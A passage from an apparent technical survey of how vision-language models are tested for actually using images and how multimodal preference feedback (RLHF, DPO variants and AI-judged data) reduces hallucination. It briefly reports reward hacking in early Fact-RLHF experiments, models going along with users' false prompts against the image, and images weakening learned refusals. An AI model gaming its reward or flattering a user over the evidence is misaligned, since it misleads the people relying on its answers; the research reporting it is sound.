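A more general method is to ask the same question without the image. If accuracy hardly drops, the benchmark is a poor test of vision. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) applied this method to four leading models from 2025 on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 university-level questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without images and 76% with them, a ratio of 63%. Part of that ratio is luck, because random guessing among the four options would give 25%. Luck plays a larger part on yes-or-no benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%.

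A model's score without the image also depends on whether it is told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues usually left the image out without comment, and the models often described a picture that did not exist. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and better in five. Asking a model to guess is a common way to screen benchmark questions, but it can miss questions that the model can answer without the image.

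A model can score well without images and still use them when it has them. Asadi and colleagues removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428. GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of these right with the images, so it was clearly using them. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question, the same filter cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This kind of filter keeps the questions on which a model's expectations mislead it, so the 15.4% probably understates what GPT-5.1 can see.

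Replacing the image avoids some of these problems. In NaturalBench, each yes-or-no question comes with two photos that have opposite answers, so a model that ignores the photos gives the same answer twice and is right exactly once. Vankadaru and DuTell found that three older LLaVA-type models lost 22–37 points of accuracy when the photo contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. For video, a tester can shuffle the frames. Xu (2026) did this in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* and also found that reinforcement learning can itself teach a model to neglect the video.

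### Misread or miscalculated?

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a bar chart shows that a pharmacy sold 40 boxes of painkillers in April and 50 in May, and the user asks by what percentage sales rose. The correct answer is 25%. One model reads the May bar as 48, calculates 8 ÷ 40 correctly, and answers 20%. Another reads both bars correctly but divides the increase by the May figure, 10 ÷ 50, and also answers 20%.

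A program that checks only the final answer marks both wrong. GRPO then makes even the correct steps less likely, including the calculation by the model that misread the chart and the readings by the model that divided by the wrong number. A third model might misread the bars as 44 and 55 and would still be rewarded, because an increase from 44 to 55 is also 25%. To tell the failures apart, a tester can supply the two sales figures as text. The model that misread the chart should then answer correctly, and the one that divided by the wrong number should still fail.

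CounterCount partly measures this split, for counting rather than charts. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of all answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave some other wrong number. Models that just counted badly would give a wider range of wrong numbers. This isn't conclusive, since a model that cannot make out a leg might also give the usual number. But Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activations contained part of the evidence needed for the right answer, and that the models attended less to the relevant parts when they gave the usual number. Strengthening that attention reduced the errors.

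Perception does become a problem when there are more parts to count. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, because a model can answer correctly by recalling the usual number, however many parts there are. A good score on ordinary images can therefore hide weak perception as well as a strong prior.

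Vankadaru and DuTell studied the same question by editing images. When they blurred a whole picture and then restored only the surprising object, nine models chose the answer the image supported 10–35 percentage points more often. Sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help any of them. Poor visibility therefore explains some failures, but when the photo is clear, the problem is how the model uses the visual evidence. They traced that evidence to a small set of attention components, mostly in the later layers, but amplifying these components reversed only 12–33% of the cases in which the model had followed its prior instead of the image.

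### Why feedback costs more

A rater can often compare two text answers just by reading them. If the answers describe a photo, the rater also has to check each claim against the photo, so a description with twelve claims needs twelve checks. If they describe a recording, the rater may have to replay the relevant passage for each claim.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe cutting annotation costs while improving the quality and variety of the data as a persistent challenge in their survey, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*. The survey identifies Fact-RLHF as the first multimodal RLHF method. Its reward model was trained on 10,000 human-labelled samples, less than a third of the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. DDPO, a variant of DPO, used only 1,400 hand-corrected samples. These sizes are weak evidence about cost because they also reflect research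 groups' budgets, and they don't measure hours worked or how often raters disagreed.

In DDPO's dataset, 41.2% of the hallucinations involve objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10% attributes such as colour, and 5.3% actions. A rater who only checked whether each object was present, as CHAIR and POPE do, would miss more than half of the errors.

Even careful reviewers can miss mistakes. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) describes a test with charts and written reports. Two people independently reviewed all 230 items, but a later audit found an item whose report did not support its assigned answer. Developers can save labour by using another model as the judge, but it may also fail to take the image into account.

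### When the picture and the text disagree

A user might upload a photo of a medicine box along with a leaflet that gives a different limit. The conflict is then between two parts of the request, rather than between the request and the model's prior knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues built 229 such conflicts, each pairing a chart with a written report that supports a different answer to the same question. They told the models that neither source had priority, then made one source progressively harder to read.

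GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly followed the chart. Among answers that clearly matched one source, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the report in 3.5% and Gemini in 14.4% when the chart was slightly blurred. Both followed the report far more often once the blur was moderate or heavy. Corrupting the report changed little, because the models were already following the chart.

The same model can favour the picture in one task and the text in another. In another test, Ghosh and colleagues paired a maths problem in plain text with a picture of a different written problem, both perfectly legible. GPT-5.6 Luna followed the plain text in 60–66% of the answers that matched one of the two problems.

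Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation based on four small open models and 2,765 conflicts. They measured how strongly each model favoured the text's answer over the image's with only the text, with only the image, and with neither. From these measurements they predicted its preference when it had both:

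$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The preference $s_J$ is the log-odds of the text's answer. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, $\pi_0$ is the preference without either, and the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ measure how much the model relies on each source. Suppose the text provides evidence of +3 and the image −2, with weights of 0.8 and 1 and $\pi_0 = 0$. Then $s_J = 0.8 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = 0.4$, so the text's answer has a probability of about 60%, even though the model gives more weight to the image.

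The equation accounted for 69–86% of the variation in the models' preferences, including for combinations of blurred images and garbled text that were not used to fit it. A rule that follows the more confident source accounted for 45–61%. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 arose largely because the text was the stronger evidence in those tests. If this holds for larger models, training a model to trust images more would be the wrong remedy for many conflicts, because a model should rely on a clear leaflet over a blurred photo of a label.

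Sometimes the conflicting text is the user's own mistake. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that overstated or otherwise misstated the number of objects in an image. Models corrected the prompt less often as the true number rose. The aims of post-training conflict here, because an assistant that learns to go along with its user can contradict the image. An image can also contain the harmful part of a request, which may weaken refusals learned from text.

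None of these tests shows what a model should do. Ghosh and colleagues required a single answer, so a model could not flag that the chart and the report disagreed. When the question is about a medicine dose, flagging the disagreement may be the most useful response, but a reward that checks only for one number cannot teach a model to do that.

### Have scale and native training narrowed the gaps?

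The strongest evidence of progress comes from WHOOPS. In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the same kind of conflict as the eleven open models. The three chose the image's answer in 90%, 92% and 95% of cases, compared with 64–82% for the open models. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers, while the commercial models wrote their own answers. The researchers left out the 10–12% of these written answers that matched neither candidate. Counting them all as answers against the image, which is surely too harsh, would lower the three scores to roughly 80–85%.

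Models appear to do worse at counting. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all sixteen models on CounterCount's normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8 27B with 62.1%. Within most open families, larger models were more accurate and gave the usual number less often, but the trend reversed in Gemma 3. Letting four open models reason at length before answering added only 3.8 points on average. The newest commercial models may do better, since Alzahrani and colleagues tested an earlier generation with reasoning turned off.

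*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reported an average accuracy of 17.05% for counting on altered pictures, with about 75% of answers matching the usual number. CounterCount's later result of 49.5% is much higher. Models may have improved, but CounterCount also uses different pictures and deliberately keeps most of the numbers small, which could also explain the difference.

An and colleagues also argue that late fusion holds a model back, but the argument is mostly theoretical so far. In Vankadaru and DuTell's test, the two open models without a conventional image encoder had the lowest scores. Fuyu, which feeds image patches straight into the language model, scored 67.5%, and Emu3, which turns images into discrete codes, scored 64.1%. Both are older models, each represented by a single version, so their scores are weak evidence about current designs. The natively trained Gemma 4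 31B's lead on CounterCount gives the argument some support, but the model has a separate encoder and is only 2.5 points ahead of Qwen3.8 27B. A convincing test would be to train two models of the same size on the same data, one natively and one from separate parts, and compare them on images that contradict what they learned in training.

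## How is feedback on multimodal answers collected and used?

Suppose a photo shows a white medicine box on a kitchen table, beside a spoon and a salt shaker. A model writes the caption "A white medicine box lies on a kitchen table beside a spoon and a glass of water." The photo has no glass of water. A person or another model could rate this caption below another one, rewrite the three wrong words, or check each claim separately. The main designs since 2023 differ in who or what gives the feedback and in the form it takes.

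### Comparing whole answers

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained the model LLaVA-RLHF on choices between two complete answers. Crowdworkers saw a picture, a conversation and two answers from the same model. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000.

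A competing caption for the photo might be "A box lies on a table." A crowdworker would choose it because nothing in it is false. But the reward model is given only the choice, not the reason, so from this pair alone it could just as well learn that short captions are better, or that captions shouldn't mention spoons. Ruling out such explanations takes many more comparisons.

In early experiments, the reward model often failed to detect hallucinations because it had started as a copy of the instruction-tuned model and had similar trouble matching text to images. This allowed reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward without doing the task better. In Fact-RLHF, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model written facts about each picture during both training and scoring. For ordinary photos, these were five captions written by people. If those captions mention a salt shaker and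 no glass, the reward model can mark down the false caption even if it cannot identify the object. Sun and colleagues also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known solution, as well as long answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

They tested the method on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, with GPT-4 scoring the answers. Ordinary RLHF left the 7-billion-parameter model's score at 1.8, although it raised the model's score on a general conversation test from 86.3 to as much as 93.4. Human preferences had made its answers more appealing but no more accurate. The version with added facts reached 2.1, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the penalties, so part of the gain may come from the limit on length. Adding human-labelled questions and captions to the supervised training had already raised the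 score from 1.3 to 1.8, a larger gain than reinforcement learning achieved.

The method also needs pictures that people have already described. Five short captions of a kitchen table could easily leave out the salt shaker.

### Correcting only the false words

Annotators often disagree about which of two long answers is better when each has its own mistakes. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by asking people to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of an answer, for example by changing "glass of water" to "salt shaker". The original and corrected answers then form a preference pair that differs only in the error, so style can't explain the preference and length can explain very little of it.

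The 1,400 corrected answers average 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Yu and colleagues made these segments count for more with DDPO, which changes how DPO computes the log-probability of an answer:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image and the prompt, $y_u$ the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the tokens in corrected segments. The weight $\gamma$ was 5, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ keeps long answers from gaining an advantage. If a caption has 20 tokens and three are in a corrected segment, those three are 15% of the tokens but carry 47% of the total weight.

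Human reviewers then looked for hallucinations in answers to 146 prompts. They found at least one in 74.7% of answers from the original model, Muffin, and in 55.5% after training. On the same test, the rate for LLaVA-RLHF was 72.6%. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only hallucinated objects, which appeared in 33.6% of answers before training and 21.9% after.

The corrections account for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues first trained the model on an existing set of visual questions with human answers, which lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total reduction. This step did not reduce hallucinated objects, however, so that part of the gain seems to come from the corrections. The special weighting mattered much less. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave an overall rate of 57.5%, which differs from the weighted result by about three answers out of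 146. One likely reason is that ordinary DPO already concentrates on the error to some extent. Any text before the first correction is identical in both answers, so its probability cancels out of the loss.

Locating the errors reduced the number of labels needed. With 200 corrected answers, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 whole-answer comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. The corrections may also make a model less likely to assume that a scene contains the objects usually found there, such as a glass on a kitchen table. LLaVA-1.5 was 9.2 percentage points more likely to hallucinate common objects in scenes where they are typical, compared with 1.7 points for the model trained on corrections, though the two models also differ in other ways.

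### Ratings from another model

AI feedback removes most of the labelling cost. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, OpenAI's early GPT-4 model with image input, as the judge. The first version of the dataset, in *Silkie* (2023), had 80,258 instructions, and the later version has about 82,400, with 399,400 preference pairs. At least four models from a pool of 12 answered each instruction. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and explained its ratings. A single request covered four answers and all three ratings, which reduced the cost to $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 for the whole dataset.

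For each pair of answers, DPO treated the one with the higher average rating as preferred. Averaging can hide an error. Suppose GPT-4V gives the caption with the glass of water 5 for helpfulness, 4 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and gives "A box lies on a table" 3, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.67 and 4.33, so the false caption is treated as preferred. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best choice and that GPT-4V may favour long but inaccurate answers. GPT-4V's ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness also had very similar distributions, which suggests that it rated answers as more accurate when they seemed helpful.

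They trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs to produce Silkie. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, even though its answers became slightly longer, and it also improved on tests of perception and reasoning. They trained another version that always preferred GPT-4V's own answer. That version's score on a perception test fell from 1,439 to 1,210, while Silkie's rose to 1,540. The ratings therefore contain useful information beyond which model wrote the answer.

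### Checking one claim at a time

A group that included several of the RLHF-V researchers combined AI feedback with precise location of errors. In the method of Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, the model first answers the same request several times with different random seeds, which yields answers similar in style. A language model then splits each answer into short factual claims and leaves out opinions. The example caption contains five:

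- there is a medicine box
- the box is white
- it lies on a kitchen table
- there is a spoon beside it
- there is a glass of water beside it

The language model turns each claim into a question, such as "Is there a glass of water beside the box?" Given the photo and the question, a multimodal labelling model outputs probabilities for "yes" and "no". If "no" is more likely, the claim is rejected. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, $S = -n_{\text{rej}}$. If the glass of water is the only rejected claim, the caption scores −1 and loses to any sampled caption that scores 0.

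This score favours short answers because each additional claim could be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped some pairs so that the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

Splitting the answers into individual claims greatly improved the labels. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs when the open labelling model LLaVA-NeXT checked each claim, compared with 66.7% when it rated whole answers. Before this training, 54.5% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a hallucinated object. Training on whole-answer ratings lowered this only to 53.1%, while training on checked claims lowered it to 20.6%. The full method, with four rounds of training and fresh answers in each, reached 10.5%. On the 146 prompts with human reviewers, which cover all kinds of hallucination, the rate fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

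The labeller passes on its own errors to the model being trained. If it also mistakes the salt shaker for a glass, it won't reject anything in the false caption. It might even reject "salt shaker" in a correct caption, and the resulting pair would train the model to repeat the mistake. With a smaller labeller, agreement with people fell to 90.0%, and 33.0% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object after training, compared with 20.6% with the larger labeller.

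Even so, a model can learn from its own checks. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, acted as its own labeller and reduced its hallucination rate on the human-reviewed test from 52.7% to 35.6%. Answering a direct question about one object is easier than writing a full description, so the model can catch some of the errors it makes while writing, but not those it also makes when asked directly. The method also misses omissions, because a caption that never mentions the salt shaker contains no false claim about it.

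### Rankings with written reasons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to human labels on a larger scale in *MM-RLHF*. They grouped 10 million existing examples by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL answered them. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked them and wrote down their reasons. Annotators wrote a correct answer if all the answers were equally bad, and added a deliberate error to one if all were equally good. This produced more than 120,000 ranked pairs.

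In the example, an annotator might rank four captions and note beside one, "No glass of water, that's a salt shaker." Ordinary reward models don't use such notes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand the notes into fuller critiques and told it not to add new claims. They then trained a reward model to write a critique first and give a score based on it. The training loss adds the next-token prediction loss for the critique to the Bradley–Terry loss for the scores.

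They compared versions of the reward model on 170 pairs, counting a question as correct only if the model ordered all its pairs correctly. The model got 50% of questions right without critiques, 57% with the annotators' short notes, and 67% with the expanded critiques. It reached 87% when given human critiques at test time. The scoring step therefore works well when the critique is right, and most of the remaining errors come from the critique. If the model's critique misses the glass of water, the score is unlikely to reflect it. The test has only about ten questions per category, so small differences mean little.

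The reward model also determines how strongly each human-labelled pair affects DPO. Four ranked captions give up to six pairs, and some of these are close calls. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference $\delta$ between the two reward scores and used it to adjust the DPO constant $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

With the paper's settings of $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, a close pair with $\delta = 0.5$ gets a $\beta$ of about 0.111, and a clear one with $\delta = 4$ gets about 0.143. At the start of DPO training, the size of a pair's update is proportional to $\beta$, so the clear pair has almost 30% more influence. $\beta$ always stays between 0.1 and 0.15, so a mistaken reward score can't dominate. In an ablation on a fifth of the data, this dynamic reward scaling did better than ordinary DPO trained on the same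 pairs. A method from text models that estimates the difference using the model being trained, instead of a separate reward model, did not help.

The largest gains were in conversation and safety. LLaVA-OneVision 7B won 37.2% of its comparisons on WildVision, a test based on real user requests, up from 15.2%. Zhang and colleagues report that conversational ability improved by 19.5% overall for this model and by 11% on average across the models they trained. Hallucination barely changed. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, and the share of descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't there fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. Scores on high-resolution tests did not improve significantly. These results suggest that training on many broad rankings can improve a model's answers overall without fixing errors like the glass of water.

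Zhang and colleagues also had models generate eight answers to each question, ranked the answers with a reward model and trained the models on the resulting pairs. This worked much less well than training on human-ranked answers from stronger models. On hard multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were sometimes wrong, so there was no good answer to prefer. The tasks differ from those in RLAIF-V, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. If a model describes a photo several times, at least one description will often leave out an object that isn't there, such as a glass of water, but the model may get a hard problem wrong every time.

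### Mixed rewards and feedback during training

The preference pairs in VLFeedback and MM-RLHF are fixed before training starts, so they reflect the model's current mistakes less and less as it changes. RLAIF-V creates new pairs in each round, and more recent methods score new answers throughout training.

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) combined several rewards in a variant of GRPO. A program checks the answer where it can, and a learned reward model scores open-ended answers. Further terms reward the required format and penalise wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. They added the length term because their model had drifted towards brief, incomplete answers, the opposite of the problem in LLaVA-RLHF. The direction of the drift depends on the reward, so a length penalty from one recipe could harm another.

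They also tried replacing the learned reward model with a 22-million-parameter text model, which takes little compute and measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer. It would probably score the example caption too high, because the caption differs from a correct one by only a few words. Their best 3-billion-parameter model improved by 9.5% on average and by 16% on mathematics. The evaluation covers mathematics, documents, charts and exam-style questions, so it provides little evidence about invented objects in captions.

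PrefMind, a method from October 2026, trains the judge and the answering model together (Zou, Hong and colleagues, *Beyond Reward Scoring*). It starts with two copies of Qwen3-VL, a generator and a critic, and 39,369 human-labelled pairs of answers. The critic compares the two answers in a pair and explains its judgement. The generator reads the explanation and makes its own judgement, and then the critic revises its first judgement. Each judgement earns a reward if it matches the human label, with a bonus for correcting a mistake and a penalty for changing a correct choice to a wrong one. If the generator's judgement and the critic's revised judgement are both right, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. The critic compares this version with the original, without labels showing which is new, and its choice sets the generator's reward.

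For the photo, both models would have to rank the caption with the glass of water as worse, as the human label does, before the generator could rewrite the better one. PrefMind improved both judgement and answers over the starting model at all three sizes tested, and had the best average answer quality of the compared methods at the two larger sizes. However, the human labels cover only the original pair, so if the generator adds a false object to its rewritten caption and the critic misses it, no human judgement corrects the reward.

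### Human or AI feedback?

| Dataset or method | Judge | What the judge assesses | Size | Reported cost or effort | Hallucination before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Two whole answers | 10,000 comparisons | $3,000 | MMHal-Bench score 1.8 → 2.1 (higher is better) |
| RLHF-V | Human annotators | False segments | 1,400 prompts | Not available | 74.7% → 55.5% of answers |
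| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | Whole answers on three scales | 82,400 instructions | About $330 | MMHal-Bench score 2.89 → 3.02 |
| RLAIF-V | Open model | Individual claims | 4,000 instructions in each of four rounds | 48 hours on eight GPUs | 67.1% → 44.5% of answers |
| MM-RLHF | Over 50 annotators | Ranked answers, with reasons | 120,000 pairs | Two months | 38.5% → 38.5% of MMHal-Bench answers |

The methods started from different models, so the last column can't be used to rank them. One comparison by a crowdworker cost 75 times as much as GPT-4V's ratings of four answers. Careful human work costs even more. Annotators for MM-RLHF needed over eight minutes for each image question with a long answer, or more than 1,270 hours for the 9,575 questions of this type.

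GPT-4V came close to human accuracy when both judged whole answers. Li and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 pairs from VLFeedback, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The 96.7% for RLAIF-V isn't comparable, because its reviewers also counted a pair as correct if they thought the two answers were equally good. By that standard, VLFeedback's pairs scored 92.3%. Agreement rates also don't capture errors that people and models both miss. All these labelling models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

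People and models tend to miss different things. RLAIF-V did not use GPT-4V to grade from pictures in its benchmark because the model so often misjudged which objects were present and how many. It gave a text-only GPT-4 long descriptions checked by people instead. Zhang and colleagues found that models also rank answers to questions that have no valid answer, such as a geometry problem with missing information. The labelling model preferred a confident wrong solution, while human annotators noticed that the problem could not be solved.

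Human feedback improved a narrower range of abilities than AI feedback when Li and colleagues trained the same model on each. They used the 1,400 human-corrected examples from RLHF-V and an equally large sample of the AI-rated VLFeedback. The human corrections reduced hallucination but lowered scores on reasoning and general ability, while the AI ratings improved perception and general ability but left hallucination about the same. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in how precisely they locate errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human versus AI feedback.

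Human-corrected answers can be worse training examples than the model's own. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from RLHF-V and trained LLaVA-1.5 on AI-labelled pairs of its own answers. After training, 10.1% of its descriptions contained a false object, compared with 25.7% when they replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones. The human text was more accurate but differed in style from the model's own writing, and the researchers suspect that the model learned some of those differences instead of the facts. Still, combining RLHF-V's human-corrected data with the AI feedback reduced hallucination more than the AI feedback alone.

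## How is direct preference optimization changed so that the model uses the image?

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer have changed, so a model can reduce it without using the image. For example, the photo of the medicine box might have two captions, an accurate one and one that adds a glass of water. After some training, the logarithm of the ratio of the accurate caption's probability to its probability under the reference model is +4, and the same quantity for the false caption is −4. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 4) = 0.8, and the loss, −log σ(0.8), is about 0.37.

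If the model has only learned to write "glass of water" less often, replacing the photo with a blank image changes neither log-ratio, so the loss stays the same. DPO rewards this model as much as one whose answer depends on what is on the table.

### Training with the pictures removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used ordinary DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 of the preference pairs used to train Silkie, once with the images and once without. Training with the images raised the MMHal-Bench score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and training without them did about as well or slightly better. Adding more pairs didn't improve the results of ordinary DPO.

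Their remedy, mDPO, has three terms. Write $r(x_m, y)$ for β times the log-ratio of answer $y$ given image $x_m$, and $\tilde{x}_m$ for a corrupted copy of the image. The loss for one pair is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x_m,y_w)-r(x_m,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(x_m,y_w)-r(\tilde{x}_m,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(x_m,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second compares the same good answer under the real image and a corrupted one. In the example, the accurate caption has a log-ratio of +4 with either image, so the second term's margin is 0 and its loss is 0.69, the same as before training. To reduce this loss, the model has to make the ratio of the caption's probability with the real photo to its probability with the corrupted one higher than it is in the reference model.

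The third term, the anchor, discourages the model from making the good answer less probable, which can happen when the loss only compares answers with each other. Log-ratios of −4 for the accurate caption and −12 for the other give the same margin of 0.8 as +4 and −4, but at −4 the accurate caption is less than 2% as probable as it was at the start. Wang and colleagues saw the probability of good answers fall in this way during training. With δ = 0, the value they used, the anchor adds a loss of 0.51 when the good answer's log-ratio is +4 and 0.91 when it is −4.

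The ablations show that the image comparison accounts for most of mDPO's improvement over ordinary DPO. After ordinary DPO, 44.3% of Bunny's descriptions included at least one object that was not in the image, compared with 27.0% after mDPO. Removing the image term from mDPO raised the rate to 40.3%, and removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%. A random crop of less than 20% of the original worked best as the corrupted image. A larger crop gave 33.7%, and an unrelated picture gave 40.7%, probably because the model could tell it from the original too easily.

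The biggest improvement was on questions that assume something false about the picture. The MMHal-Bench score on these questions rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17, though the benchmark has only about a dozen of them. A model can reliably contradict the false premise in the user's text only by using the image.

A random crop does not reliably remove the evidence needed to answer. If the crop still shows the dosage on the medicine box, the second term penalises the model for reading the label correctly. *PEA-DPO* (Wu and Wang, 2026) reports that models in multimodal preference training still often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with critical content removed. Wu and Wang and several other groups have since built more targeted image comparisons.

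### Rejected answers made to order

Another approach changes the preference pairs more than the loss. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui et al., 2024) introduces POVID, which treats existing answers as correct and generates incorrect ones to pair with them. The researchers took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and had GPT-4V insert plausible errors into each answer, such as a wrong colour, a wrong relationship, or an object that isn't in the picture but often appears with those that are.

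A second stage added noise to the images during training. At each position in the correct answer, the model predicted the next token from the noisy image, and these predictions formed a second rejected answer. The noise makes the model rely more on its language prior. After a phrase like "there are a knife and", "fork" became more likely than "plate", the object actually in the photo. With too much noise, "pixel" became the most likely word.

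POVID reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an object not in the image from 66.8% to 31.8%. Using only the inserted errors reduced it to 39.6%, and using only the noisy images reduced it to 50.4%.

The benefit of the noise did not carry over to LLaVA 1.6, a stronger model. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple tested 5,000 POVID pairs on it in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024). Adding the noise-triggered answers lowered seven of eight benchmark scores compared with using the GPT-4V errors alone. They suspect that predicting one token at a time produces nonsense, for example by changing only half of a noun phrase. In their own version, the model completes whole sentences while about 99% of the image tokens are hidden. The model trained with these as the rejected answers mentioned more of the objects in a picture than the one trained with GPT-4V's errors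 (75.6% against 71.8%), but scored lower on a hallucination test (2.71 against 2.93).

They also found that a reward model trained on POVID pairs chose correctly in 99% of new POVID pairs but in only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, far below chance. The good answer is the original text in POVID but the corrected text in RLHF-V, so the reward model may have learned to recognise the unedited answer, which requires no image. A model trained with DPO could learn the same shortcut.

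Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had already tried to remove clues of this kind. In their method, HA-DPO, a model describes 2,000 images and GPT-4 corrects the descriptions using detailed human annotations. GPT-4 then rewrites both the original and corrected descriptions in its own style. Without this step, training eventually made the model repeat the same word or sentence.

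HA-DPO raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions from 51% to 86%. But MiniGPT-4 had answered yes to 98.7% of those questions before training and 42.2% afterwards, so much of the gain comes from correcting a bias toward yes. In free-form descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

### Answers the model could have written

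In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) retested the released POVID and HA-DPO models on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object labels. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 34.7% of its answers before DPO, 34.3% after POVID and 35.6% after HA-DPO. Yang and colleagues attribute such weak results to off-policy answers, which the model would almost never produce itself. Errors inserted into an answer differ from the ones the model makes, so training against them does little to prevent the model's own errors.

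Suppose GPT-4V writes a corrected caption to which the model gives a probability of $10^{-25}$. Training can raise the caption's log-ratio to +40 and still leave its probability at about one in 40 million, so the model will hardly ever write it. Yet with β = 0.1 the margin is already 4, even if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed. DPO weights each update by σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.02, so the model has almost stopped learning from this pair. Yang and colleagues also argue that an answer with zero probability under the reference model can never be learned, because the KL penalty would be infinite. Language models do not assign exactly zero, so in practice an answer becomes harder to learn as its probability under the reference model falls.

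Their method, OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised tuning on the corrected answers and on reference answers makes both more probable. The tuned model becomes the new reference model.
4. DPO then trains on the pairs, with an anchor and an image comparison like those in mDPO. The corrupted images have 30% of their pixels masked.

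The hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 34.7% to 23.2% after the supervised step and to 11.6% after DPO. Without the supervised step, DPO on the same data lowered the rate only to 22.6%. This is good evidence for combining the two steps, although supervised tuning alone did nearly as well as DPO alone. Without the image comparison, the rate was 15.4%, and 15.7% of answers got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

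RLAIF-V, which compares a model's own answers, reached 16.2% with 16,000 samples, but it scored higher on MMHal-Bench, with 3.00 against OPA-DPO's 2.83. OPA-DPO took its reference answers from RLAIF-V's preferred ones, so its small sample size understates the labelling it relied on. The argument about off-policy answers fits Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that LLaVA-1.5 learned less from human-corrected answers than from its own.

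### Weighting pairs by difficulty

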